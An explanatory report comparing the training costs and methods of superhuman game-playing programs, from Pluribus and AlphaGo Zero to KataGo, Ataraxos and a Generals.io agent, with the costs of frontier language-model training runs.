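| Libratus (2017) | 2 | 3 million (6 million with idle cores) | 1,400 cores |
| Modicum (2018) | 2 | 700 | 4 cores |
| Pluribus (2019) | 6 | 12,400 | 28 cores |

DeepStack, from a different research group, also stopped its search early. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that limiting the search to four actions reduced the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. But the program estimated the value of a position with a neural network that took into account what each player might believe about the other's cards. To train the network, the developers had to solve a huge number of poker situations in advance, which took over a million core-hours.

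Pluribus also needs far less hardware than Libratus during play, so the researchers did not make training cheap by shifting the computation to the match. At its usual 20 seconds per hand, Pluribus uses about 1,600 core-hours on its 28-core machine to play 10,000 hands, roughly an eighth of what training used.

### The matches against professionals

Pluribus's best-known result comes from 10,000 hands in which one copy of the program played five professionals at a time. The players knew which opponent was the program and kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study its habits. They shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on results.

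A good player can easily lose over 10,000 hands through bad luck, so the researchers corrected the score with a method called AIVAT. If Pluribus gets a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts roughly what a player would expect to win with them. Because Pluribus has a strategy for every hand it might have held, AIVAT also estimates how those hands would have done. These corrections don't favour either side on average, and they reduce the variance by a factor of about nine. Without them, the standard error of 25 thousandths of a big blind would have been about 75, and Pluribus's win rate of 48 would have been indistinguishable from luck.

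Even with the correction, a few hands could change the result. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including those would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9.

In a second experiment, champion players Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus receives no information about its opponents' identities and doesn't adapt to them. For each hand, the researchers also had another copy of Pluribus play the human's cards, and compared the two results. The two men lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014). Elias's loss of 40 was statistically significant on its own, but Ferguson's loss of 25 was not.

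Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, played another 5,000 hands against Pluribus after the researchers submitted the final version of their paper. Facebook AI reports that he lost 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 10 thousandths, which is close to a draw. The experiments are good evidence that Pluribus beats strong professionals as a group, but they don't show that it beats the best one.

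### What the $144 leaves out

Facebook paid the professional players $56,000 for the two experiments in the paper, almost 400 times the $144 cost of training the program. Those matches were needed to show that the program was superhuman.

The $150 figure also leaves out earlier versions of Pluribus. The researchers chose its bet sizes by hand, based on which sizes those versions had tended to use, so they must have trained the program more than once. They haven't published how much computing this took. They did publish figures for Libratus, whose experiments and evaluation used 13 million core-hours, more than twice as much as its blueprint stage. At Pluribus's price per core-hour, that would cost about $150,000.

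Both programs drew on more than 16 years of research on computer poker in Sandholm's group. The $144 is a fair price for repeating the run with the finished code. But the researchers kept the code private because people play poker for money, and published only an outline of the main algorithms, so anyone else would have to write the program first.

### Why the method suits poker

Everyone at a poker table sees the bets and the shared cards, so each player's only hidden information is two cards. There are 52 × 51 ÷ 2 = 1,326 possible two-card hands, few enough for Pluribus to keep a complete list of the hands each player might have, with a probability for each, and update it after every betting round. It can also work out what it would do with every hand on its own list. Most players fold early in six-player poker, which usually rules out most of the list before a search begins.

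The same approach would not work in a game like Stratego, where players hide the identities of all their pieces and there are far too many possibilities to list. DeepStack's search method also needs more compute as hidden information grows. Even in two-player poker, its network takes more than 2,000 input numbers to describe what the players might hold.

Poker hands are also short. At the end of its search, Pluribus can estimate who will win by playing out the rest of the hand, but in a longer game this could take much more computation. When Brown and colleagues replaced these simulated endings in Modicum with a small neural network, the program went from narrowly beating Baby Tartanian8 to losing to it by 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

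Finally, poker players have little opportunity to communicate or cooperate. Facebook AI points out that existing self-play methods fail even in some very simple games that require coordination, so the lack of a guarantee with more than two players could matter much more outside poker.

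## Why did the first superhuman Go programs cost millions?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Both players see the whole board, so a Go program doesn't have to reason about hidden cards as Pluribus does. Go is difficult because a game can continue in so many ways. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess.

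AlphaGo learned first from 30 million positions in human games and then from self-play. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. But the best-known cost estimate, about $35 million, is for the next program, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. It started from random play and used no human games.

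### 1,600 evaluations for every move

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, which guides the search towards promising ones, and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move along the line.
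2. The program plays one of the moves that the simulations tried most often, then does the same for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. The training software adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices the search made, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

In each simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score at every step:

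score of a move = average evaluation so far + *c* × network's probability × √(simulations so far) ÷ (1 + simulations of this move)

The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations from a position. The network gave move A a probability of 40%, and the search has tried it 60 times with an average evaluation of 0.50. Its score is 0.50 + 0.4 × 10 ÷ 61, or 0.57. Move B has a probability of 5% and an average of 0.45, but the search has tried it only twice, so its score is 0.45 + 0.05 × 10 ÷ 3, or 0.62. The next simulation therefore tries move B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

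The search usually finds better moves than the network would on its own, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate. As the network improves, so does the search. But this method takes a lot of computing. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At about 211 moves per game and 1,600 evaluations per move, that is roughly 1.65 trillion network evaluations.

Updating the network took less than 0.3% as much computing as playing the games. DeepMind used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions in total. Learning from a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, so the updates required about as much arithmetic as 4.3 billion evaluations.

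Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who later started the open-source Go program Leela Zero, found the same imbalance when he timed the network on a consumer graphics card. In *Zero performance* (2017), a message to a computer Go mailing list, he calculated that one card would need 9.3 seconds for each self-play move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4. Generating the 29 million games in DeepMind's longer run would take his card about 1,700 years. The card could do the network updates between two saved versions in about four and a half hours, but it would need 8.5 days to play the 400 games that DeepMind used to test a new version against the current best.

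### Rebuilding the $35 million estimate

DeepMind reported how many games AlphaGo Zero played and how long each move took, but not how many machines generated the games. Dan Huang worked this out in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). For the three-day run, the calculation is:

- At 0.4 seconds a move, one machine can make 72 × 3,600 ÷ 0.4 = 648,000 moves in 72 hours.
- The run needed 4.9 million games × 211 moves, or about 1.03 billion moves, which takes 1,595 machines.
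- With four TPUs in each machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs.
- At $6.50 per TPU-hour, 72 hours cost about $3 million.

Huang's $35 million estimate covers only the longer run, which lasted 40 days. That run had about six times as many games as the three-day run. Its network had twice as many layers, so Huang assumed that each move took twice as long. Together these make the 40-day run about 12 times as expensive, at $35.4 million. Huang describes the $35 million as the cost of replicating the paper's experiments, but including the three-day run brings the total to $38.3 million.

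The shorter run is the relevant one for estimating the cost of superhuman Go. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The 40-day run produced an even stronger player, which won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

### Testing the estimate

The number of TPUs is the first doubtful input. Huang assumed that the self-play machines had four TPUs each, but the four-TPU machine DeepMind describes is the one AlphaGo Zero used in matches. *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a blog analysis, instead treats 0.4 seconds as the time a single TPU needs for a move. With slightly longer games, this gives about 2,000 TPUs. It reports that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, confirmed the number. At the same hourly price, 2,000 TPUs would cost about $940,000 for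 three days.

The price is also doubtful. Google began renting out TPUs in February 2018, four months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) quotes Google's announcement, which gives $6.50 an hour as the price of a "Cloud TPU" of four chips, but Huang applied that price to each TPU. The rented chips were probably also a newer generation than the ones DeepMind used, since DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's successor mostly on first-generation TPUs and probably did the same with AlphaGo Zero.

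Counting operations gives an estimate of what it cost to train AlphaGo Zero. Its smaller network has about 40 main layers. Each layer computes 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board, and each number takes 2,304 multiplications and about as many additions. One evaluation therefore takes about 17 billion operations, and the 1.65 trillion evaluations in the three-day run take about 2.8 × 10²² operations. A Cloud TPU had a peak speed of 180 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the three-day run would have cost about $700,000 to rent, and at 20% about $1.4 million. The same method gives $8 million to $17 million for the 40-day run.

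The two corrections can't be combined. Pricing 2,000 TPUs at a quarter of $6.50 an hour each would bring the three-day run down to about $230,000, but that is the price of a single chip in a Cloud TPU, which could do at most 45 trillion operations per second. Each of the 2,000 TPUs would have had to average more than 50 trillion.

These are all prices for an outside customer, while DeepMind used its parent company's chips. The only figure from DeepMind is in Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, where chief executive Demis Hassabis estimates that the hardware cost $25 million. The article applies this figure to four TPUs, which would make them more than $6 million each. It is much more plausible as the purchase price of the whole training system, which would be $12,500 each for 2,000 TPUs.

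If so, DeepMind's own cost was far below $35 million. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, $25 million of hardware loses about $900,000 in value over 40 days and less than $70,000 over three days. Electricity, staff and earlier runs would be extra, including at least one preliminary run DeepMind did to tune the search settings.

The millions of dollars attributed to the first superhuman Go programs are mainly what an outsider would have had to pay to repeat the work. For the run that first reached superhuman level without human games, $1 million is a better estimate of that price than $3 million.

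### Hardware for matches and hardware for training

The 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs often given as AlphaGo's hardware were the largest setup that Silver and colleagues tested for searching during play in their 2016 paper. These figures are sometimes mistaken for the hardware used to train the program. The standard version ran on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, and the version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs.

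The figure is also often linked to the match against Lee Sedol, but the hardware used in a match doesn't indicate the cost of training. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, AlphaGo used 48 TPUs in that match. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero beat the same version using only four, but training it from scratch had taken a data centre, with many hundreds or thousands of TPUs.

The hardware used in play does affect strength. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero's larger network, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with a search of five seconds per move. Without search, when it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, below the 3,739 of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol.

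### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, in a separate training run for each game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and only 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. After eight hours, or about 40,000 TPU-hours of self-play, the Go version overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, after four hours. The full Go run took about 41 TPU-years.

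OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, used more than twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run but only a fifth of the estimate for its 40-day run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives its training compute as 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. OpenAI trained the program for 180 days over ten months, because the team had to restart or go back to earlier versions several times. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions in a best-of-three match.

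### The same game for a fiftieth of the computing

AlphaGo Zero's training code was not public, so others set out to reproduce its results. Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed DeepMind's method closely and used 2,000 V100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time. It produced its best version after about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Leela Zero, which ran on computing donated by volunteers, took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating self-play learning in Go*.

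KataGo needed far less compute. David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, began it as a personal project, and the firm helped him with the training runs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the main run, in which KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 V100s. The run used 513 GPU-days, or about 12,300 GPU-hours, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF used.

| Training run | Chips generating games | Chip-hours |
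|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | about 2,000 or 6,380 TPUs, depending on the estimate | 144,000 to 459,000 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | about 360,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | about 650,000 |
| KataGo, 19 days | at most 28 V100s | about 12,300 |

Wu tested KataGo against ELF's final network. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches where both had the same time per move. So KataGo's saving didn't come from accepting a weaker player, though part of Pluribus's saving over Libratus probably did.

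KataGo was cheaper to train than AlphaGo Zero because each game took much less compute to generate and the network learned more from it. The number of games was similar, at 4.2 million for KataGo and 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

The first change was to vary the amount of search from move to move. Each game gives the network only one result for learning to predict the winner, so many quick games are better for this than a few careful ones. Learning which moves to play requires deeper searches. KataGo therefore did a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, and the network learned only from positions with a full search. At first, a full search had 600 simulations and a quick one 100, for an average of 225 per move. These later rose to 1,000 and 200, for an average of 400, compared with ELF's 1,600 on every move.

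KataGo also learned to predict the winning margin and which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the predictions for each point show where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't, so the network needs fewer games to correct it.

To measure the effect of each technique, Wu trained versions of KataGo without it for about two days and estimated how much longer they took to reach the same strength:

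| Technique | Longer training without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Letting distant parts of the board influence each other in the network | 1.60 times |
| Giving the network Go-specific information, such as which stones it can capture | 1.55 times |
| Varying the amount of search | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |

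Multiplying the speedups from all six techniques makes training about nine times as fast. The two techniques specific to Go contribute a factor of about 2.6, and the four general ones about 3.6. Wu thinks nine is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short tests ended.

Some of the remaining factor of five or six probably comes from starting with a small network. By Wu's rough measure, KataGo's first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation as the final one. The program switched to a larger network each time that network caught up with the current one, and used the full-size network only after seven and a half days. Software differences may explain some of the rest. Wu lacked the resources to repeat ELF's or AlphaZero's training for an exact comparison.

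Leela Zero is harder to compare with KataGo because its training lasted years, had bugs at the start, and sometimes used games from ELF's networks. Wu estimates that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient.

The KataGo run would cost about $13,000 to $22,000 at the median rental prices that Sarı's index recorded for older chips between 2024 and 2026, and ELF's would cost $690,000 to $1.15 million. Renting V100s in 2019 would probably have cost more, but the ratio between the two programs would be the same. KataGo needed only part of its run to become superhuman. According to its project page, it first reached that strength in perhaps three to six days on about 29 GPUs, which would cost about $2,200 to $7,400 at the same prices.

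KataGo's training continued after the original run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, reports that the program's latest networks had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the original run and more than half of what ELF used. Better methods made superhuman play much cheaper, but the developers of the strongest program still used a lot of computing.

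In 2026, former Google robotics researcher Eric Jang rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of AI coding tools. He says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". Jang reports on the *AutoGo* project page that his best model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo network. This result depends heavily on how much search each program gets, so it doesn't show that AutoGo is stronger in general. But the project makes it plausible that one person can now train a very strong Go program for less than the cost of KataGo's 19-day run.

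### When language models were the cheap ones

Pluribus was far cheaper to train than GPT-4, but in 2017 the relationship between game agents and language models was closer to the reverse. The first transformer, which Google researchers trained for translation that year, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took about 4,000 times as much, and its 40-day run almost 50,000 times as much. At the 2018 price of a Cloud TPU and 40% utilisation, the transformer would have cost about $175 to train, not far from the cost of Pluribus.

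One translation model can't represent every language model of the time, but language models soon became more expensive to train than the Go programs. Dodge (2021) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $10 million on training GPT-3, released in 2020, which is within the range of the rental estimates for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. GPT-4's final run, two years later, would have cost $78 million at cloud prices.

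Over the same few years, the cost of a superhuman Go program fell to a small fraction of what it had been. Such a program has a fixed standard to meet, so better methods let developers meet it with less computing. But a frontier language model has to compete with the best models of its time, which gives its developer a reason to spend the savings on a larger run. Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run roughly tripled each year across 124 machine learning systems from 2009 to 2022.

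## How did the cost of a superhuman Stratego program fall to under $8,000?

Stratego is a board wargame in which two players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. Each player arranges 40 pieces on four rows of a 10 × 10 board, and then they take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the other's Flag.

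Stratego pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, far too many for a program to list them all, as Pluribus does with poker hands. Games are also long. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's program DeepNash, estimates that the tree of possible games has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go.

DeepNash learned from self-play and reached the level of human experts, but it lost to the best players. In 2025, a team of six university researchers finished Ataraxos, which beat the most successful player in Stratego's history. Training Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much as training DeepNash.

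### Two training bills

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100s for a week and 4 for four days |
| Chip-hours | 1.5 to 2.2 million, if a node is one chip | about 3,070 |
| Cost at 2025 cloud prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |

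*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ataraxos, gives both cost estimates. The DeepNash estimate is the weaker of the two. DeepMind published the number of TPU nodes, but the researchers relied on a DeepNash author's recollection for the training time and the type of chip, a TPU v3. The estimate works out to about $2 per node-hour. If each node held several chips, the true cost could be several times higher.

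The largest part of the saving came from training Ataraxos on about 34 times fewer games, and another part came from newer chips. A TPU v3 chip has a peak speed of about 123 trillion FLOP per second, an eighth of an H100's, and the H100s cost at most $2.60 an hour. A dollar therefore bought about six times as much peak compute on the H100s as on TPU v3s. DeepMind could not have saved money this way in early 2022 because H100s were not yet on sale.

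Fewer games and cheaper arithmetic explain a factor of about 200 in the fall in cost. The remaining factor of two or three must come from using less chip time per game, after allowing for the faster chips. These factors are rough because they rely on a training time recalled from memory and count each node as one chip. But they suggest that learning more from each game reduced the cost more than playing each game more cheaply did.

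Like Pluribus's $144, the $8,000 covers only the final training runs, not the tests of individual techniques described below.

### Learning more from each game

In a game with hidden information, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors plays rock slightly too often. Its copy learns to answer with paper, the program switches to scissors, and before long it is back at rock. The regret method behind Pluribus gets around this by averaging the strategies from all of training. Averaging is harder with neural networks, so Ataraxos instead keeps the swings in strategy small from the start.

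The main tool is regularisation, a penalty that pulls the strategy back towards random play. Roughly, each update to the program's choice of moves tries to maximise:

expected gain − *α* × distance from random play − *β* × distance from the previous strategy

With a large *α*, the swings stay small, but the program plays too randomly to be strong. Lowering *α* lets it choose better moves more consistently. But with a weaker penalty, updates of the same size can make the strategy cycle again, so the updates have to shrink too. Over about 42,000 rounds of training, *α* fell from 0.05 to 0.002, a factor of about 24. The learning rate, which helps set the size of each update, fell by a factor of 20.

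Sokota and colleagues consider this matching of the two schedules their core innovation. The penalty itself was not new, since DeepNash also used regularised self-play. When the researchers lowered *α* too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then lost variety, which made it less able to learn and often easy to exploit. When they lowered it too slowly, the program stayed weak.

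Ataraxos also learns only from its most informative moves. After each move, the training software compares the program's estimate of its chances with a revised estimate based on what happened next. A large difference in either direction means the program can learn from the move. Once one side has effectively won, most moves change nothing. Ataraxos trains on the quarter of moves with the largest differences and discards the rest, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. The program also learned more per game and ended up stronger, which the researchers say they can't yet explain.

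The researchers tested the filter and the two schedules by removing one at a time and repeating the training with three random starting points. Each removal made the program substantially weaker. But they left the other settings unchanged, and retuning them might have recovered some of the loss.

A rule change also helped. On the website where top players compete, a game is a draw after 200 moves without a battle. The researchers lowered the limit to 100 during training and got a stronger program, perhaps because its copies spent less time shuffling pieces around.

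### Keeping the game on the GPU

In many self-play systems, an ordinary processor carries out the game's rules while a GPU runs the neural network, and each sits idle at times while the other works. Sokota and colleagues wrote a Stratego simulator that runs on the GPU itself, with each GPU playing 1,536 games at once. The simulator saves a lot of memory by rebuilding the network's large training inputs from the game's history when they are needed, instead of storing them.

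The simulator made the project feasible on a university's computers. The researchers designed it for about 10 million board updates per second, but the training run needed only about 340,000 per second across all 16 GPUs, or 208 billion in a week. Most of the time went on running and training the network that chooses the moves, so a faster simulator would have saved very little.

### Guessing the hidden pieces

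DeepNash plays without search. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that the tree searches used in games like chess could not scale to Stratego. Ataraxos does search, but only over a sample of the possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.

The samples come from a belief network, which uses what a player can see to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one by one. Its training data comes from self-play and needs no labeling by hand, because the simulator records every piece's true type. The belief network has 57 million parameters, almost four times as many as the 15-million-parameter network that chooses moves, but training it took only an eighth of the total chip-hours.

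Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements and tries its legal moves against them. It plays each line forward for 40 moves, with its own network choosing for both sides, and then has the network estimate who is winning. It does this 1,000 times in all, averages the estimates for each move, and makes one further update of the kind it made in training, for the current position only:

new probability of a move ∝ [e^value × (random-play probability)^*α* × (network's probability)^*β*]^(1 ÷ (*α* + *β*))

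During play, *α* is 0.002 and *β* is 0.02. Move values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Suppose the network would choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, and random play would choose them equally often. If the search gives A a value of 0.10 and B a value of 0.12, the probability of B rises from 40% to 63%. If B's value is 0.20 instead, the probability rises to about 98%.

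The search takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, which costs less than a tenth of a cent. It raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which gives an expected score of about 67% against the version without search. When the researchers replaced the belief network with guesses that assumed a random opponent, the rating was 2,148, though the margins of error overlap. Removing the pull towards the network's own choices lowered the rating to 1,733, well below that of the network without search, because the program began to exploit quirks in its own play that other opponents didn't share.

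### How strong are the two programs?

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national titles, and has ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks and won one, drew four and lost 15. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all the games. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw.

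If the games had been independent, a program no better than Niemeijer would have had less than a 0.03% chance of such a lopsided result. They weren't quite independent, because he was learning as he played, but that should have helped him. In August 2025, Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against people attending the world championship and won 38. These opponents were a more varied group, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the program plays against the very best.

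DeepNash's best-known record is 42 wins in 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Google DeepMind announced that this gave it an all-time top-three ranking on the site. Sokota and colleagues argue that the ranking is weak evidence of how well DeepNash would do against top human players, because most strong players had already left Gravon, and the site's final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's typical weaknesses.

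That criticism comes from the developers of a rival program, but DeepNash's later results support it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against Niemeijer and most of the other highest-ranked players it faced. The Ataraxos team asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that its code no longer worked, so the two programs can only be compared by their results against humans. On that evidence, Ataraxos is clearly stronger, so its lower cost did not come from accepting a weaker player.

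### The same approach in three other games

Sokota and colleagues trained separate programs for three more games with hidden information. Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

| Game | Hardware for the final runs | Chip-hours |
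|---|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego | 4 H100s for 12 days and 1 for two days | 1,200 |
| Hanabi (for each number of players) | 1 L40, a cheaper Nvidia GPU, for three days | 72 |
| Dou dizhu | 4 H100s for two days and eight hours | 224 |

At $2.60 an hour, the H100 time would cost about $3,100 for Barrage and $580 for dou dizhu.

The Barrage program played 50 games against each of three of the world's top four players. Without search, it beat the fourth-ranked player 29 to 17, the third-ranked 36 to 12, and the top-ranked, Niemeijer, 26 to 21, with a few draws in each series. Niemeijer then played another 50 games against the version with search and lost 31 to 14. Barrage games are short and involve a lot of luck, so margins this wide are convincing only over many games.

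The researchers compared their Hanabi and dou dizhu programs only with other programs. The Hanabi programs set new records with two, three, four and five players, and the two-player program needed about a hundredth of the computing used for the previous record. Search helped most with five players, where it raised the share of perfect scores from 27% to 58%. In dou dizhu, the new program beat PerfectDou, the previous best, by an average of about 0.2 points per deal over 10,000 deals.

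The researchers had to adapt the method for each game. For example, they kept the learning rate for moves constant when training the Barrage program, although gradually lowering it had been crucial in the full game.

### What a faster simulator can and can't explain

The browser game Generals.io is a better test of how much simulator speed matters, because the same researcher built two learning programs for it, one with a slow simulator and one with a fast one. Two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, seeing only the squares next to their own territory. A player wins by capturing the enemy's "general".

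Matej Straka built the first agent for his master's thesis at Charles University in Prague. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) reports that the agent's simulator ran on ordinary processors at about 3,500 steps a second. The agent trained on a single H100, spending three hours learning to imitate 16,320 games between humans and then 36 hours in self-play. It ranked among the top 25 players and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written program. It won only about one game in ten against the top five humans.

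Straka thought most of the agent's limitations came from the slow supply of games, so he rewrote the simulator to run on a GPU. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) puts the new simulator's speed at about 50 million steps a second, over 10,000 times the old one's. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports more careful measurements of both. On the same processors, the old simulator ran 8,800 steps a second and the new one 684,000. On one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the new one reached 42.8 million. Better software therefore multiplied the simulator's speed by about 78, and the GPU multiplied it by about another 63.

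The new agent has 15.4 million parameters and trained for seven days on four H200s, or 672 chip-hours. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and was first in all ten weekly rankings while it played there. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and the 2025 agent by 22 to 1.

Training sped up far less than the simulator did. Straka says the new agent trained on 260 billion samples, compared with 143 million for the old one. The timings in the later paper suggest a lower figure, about 70 billion game turns, or 140 billion samples if each player's view counts separately. On these estimates, the new agent trained on 1,000 to 1,800 times as many samples but used almost 19 times as many GPU-hours for self-play, so samples per GPU-hour rose only 50- to 100-fold.

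The cost fell because the simulator was no longer the bottleneck. In tests on one H200, training processed about 29,000 turns a second, and the simulator took roughly 1% of the training time or less. The neural network took most of the rest. The simulator's record speed requires about 262,000 games in parallel, while training ran 512 on each GPU.

Several other things changed between the two agents:

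- The new agent never saw human games. At first it would almost never have found the enemy general by playing at random, so the researchers started the two generals only two to six squares apart and gradually increased the distance.
- It learned only from wins and losses. The old agent also got a small reward for gaining land, armies and castles, a technique called reward shaping.
- It played only against its current self, while the old agent played against a pool of three earlier versions.
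- It used a transformer, and the whole network kept learning during self-play. To save time, Straka had updated only the last layers of the old agent's network at that stage.
- It adopted the filter from Ataraxos. In 24-hour tests, versions with the filter finished 150 to 250 Elo points above those without it, mainly because they completed more rounds of training.
- It played with a running average of its network's recent parameters, which was worth 65 Elo points on average and 32 near the end of training.

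Nobody trained the new agent with the old simulator, so we can't tell exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the improvement. But at 3,500 steps a second, one machine would have needed about 230 days to play 70 billion turns, so finishing in a week would have required dozens of such machines.

The speed also seems to have made some older techniques less necessary. In a test with four runs of each kind, agents trained with reward shaping led those trained without it by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but by only 90 after 48. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to keep shrinking with more training. Straka had earlier found that shaping slowed learning from the start, but the later test was better controlled.

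Training costs rose despite the faster simulator. The 2025 agent used 39 H100-hours, which would cost less than $100 at $2 an hour. At $2 to $4 an hour for an H200, the 2026 agent would have cost about $1,300 to $2,700. The extra money bought superhuman play. The researchers released the simulator and the agent publicly. By the time Straka wrote his account, the agent had fallen to second place on the ladder.

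## What does it cost to train a frontier language model?

The highest published cost estimate for a final training run is about $490 million, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used much less computing power, probably worth about $160 million or less at ordinary rental prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which performed nearly as well as the best models available in December 2024.

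Even the DeepSeek figure is at least 2,000 times what it cost to train the superhuman Generals.io agent.

### The most expensive run on record

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 using both the cloud-price and the amortised method, and each gave a median of $490 million. Electricity would account for only about $39 million of this, based on an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours at 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's assumed price range.

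In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The 95% confidence interval was 2.0 to 3.1, a range that makes a large difference over several years. Epoch AI wrote in its summary of the study that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the growth continued. A newer estimate from Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year and the growth in training compute at 5 times a year since 2020. Compute grows faster than cost because each dollar buys more arithmetic every year.

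The table starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applies each growth rate.

| Growth per year | July 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | $200 million | $400 million | $560 million |
| 2.4 times | $310 million | $740 million | $1.1 billion |
| 3.1 times | $560 million | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 3.5 times | $740 million | $2.6 billion | $4.7 billion |

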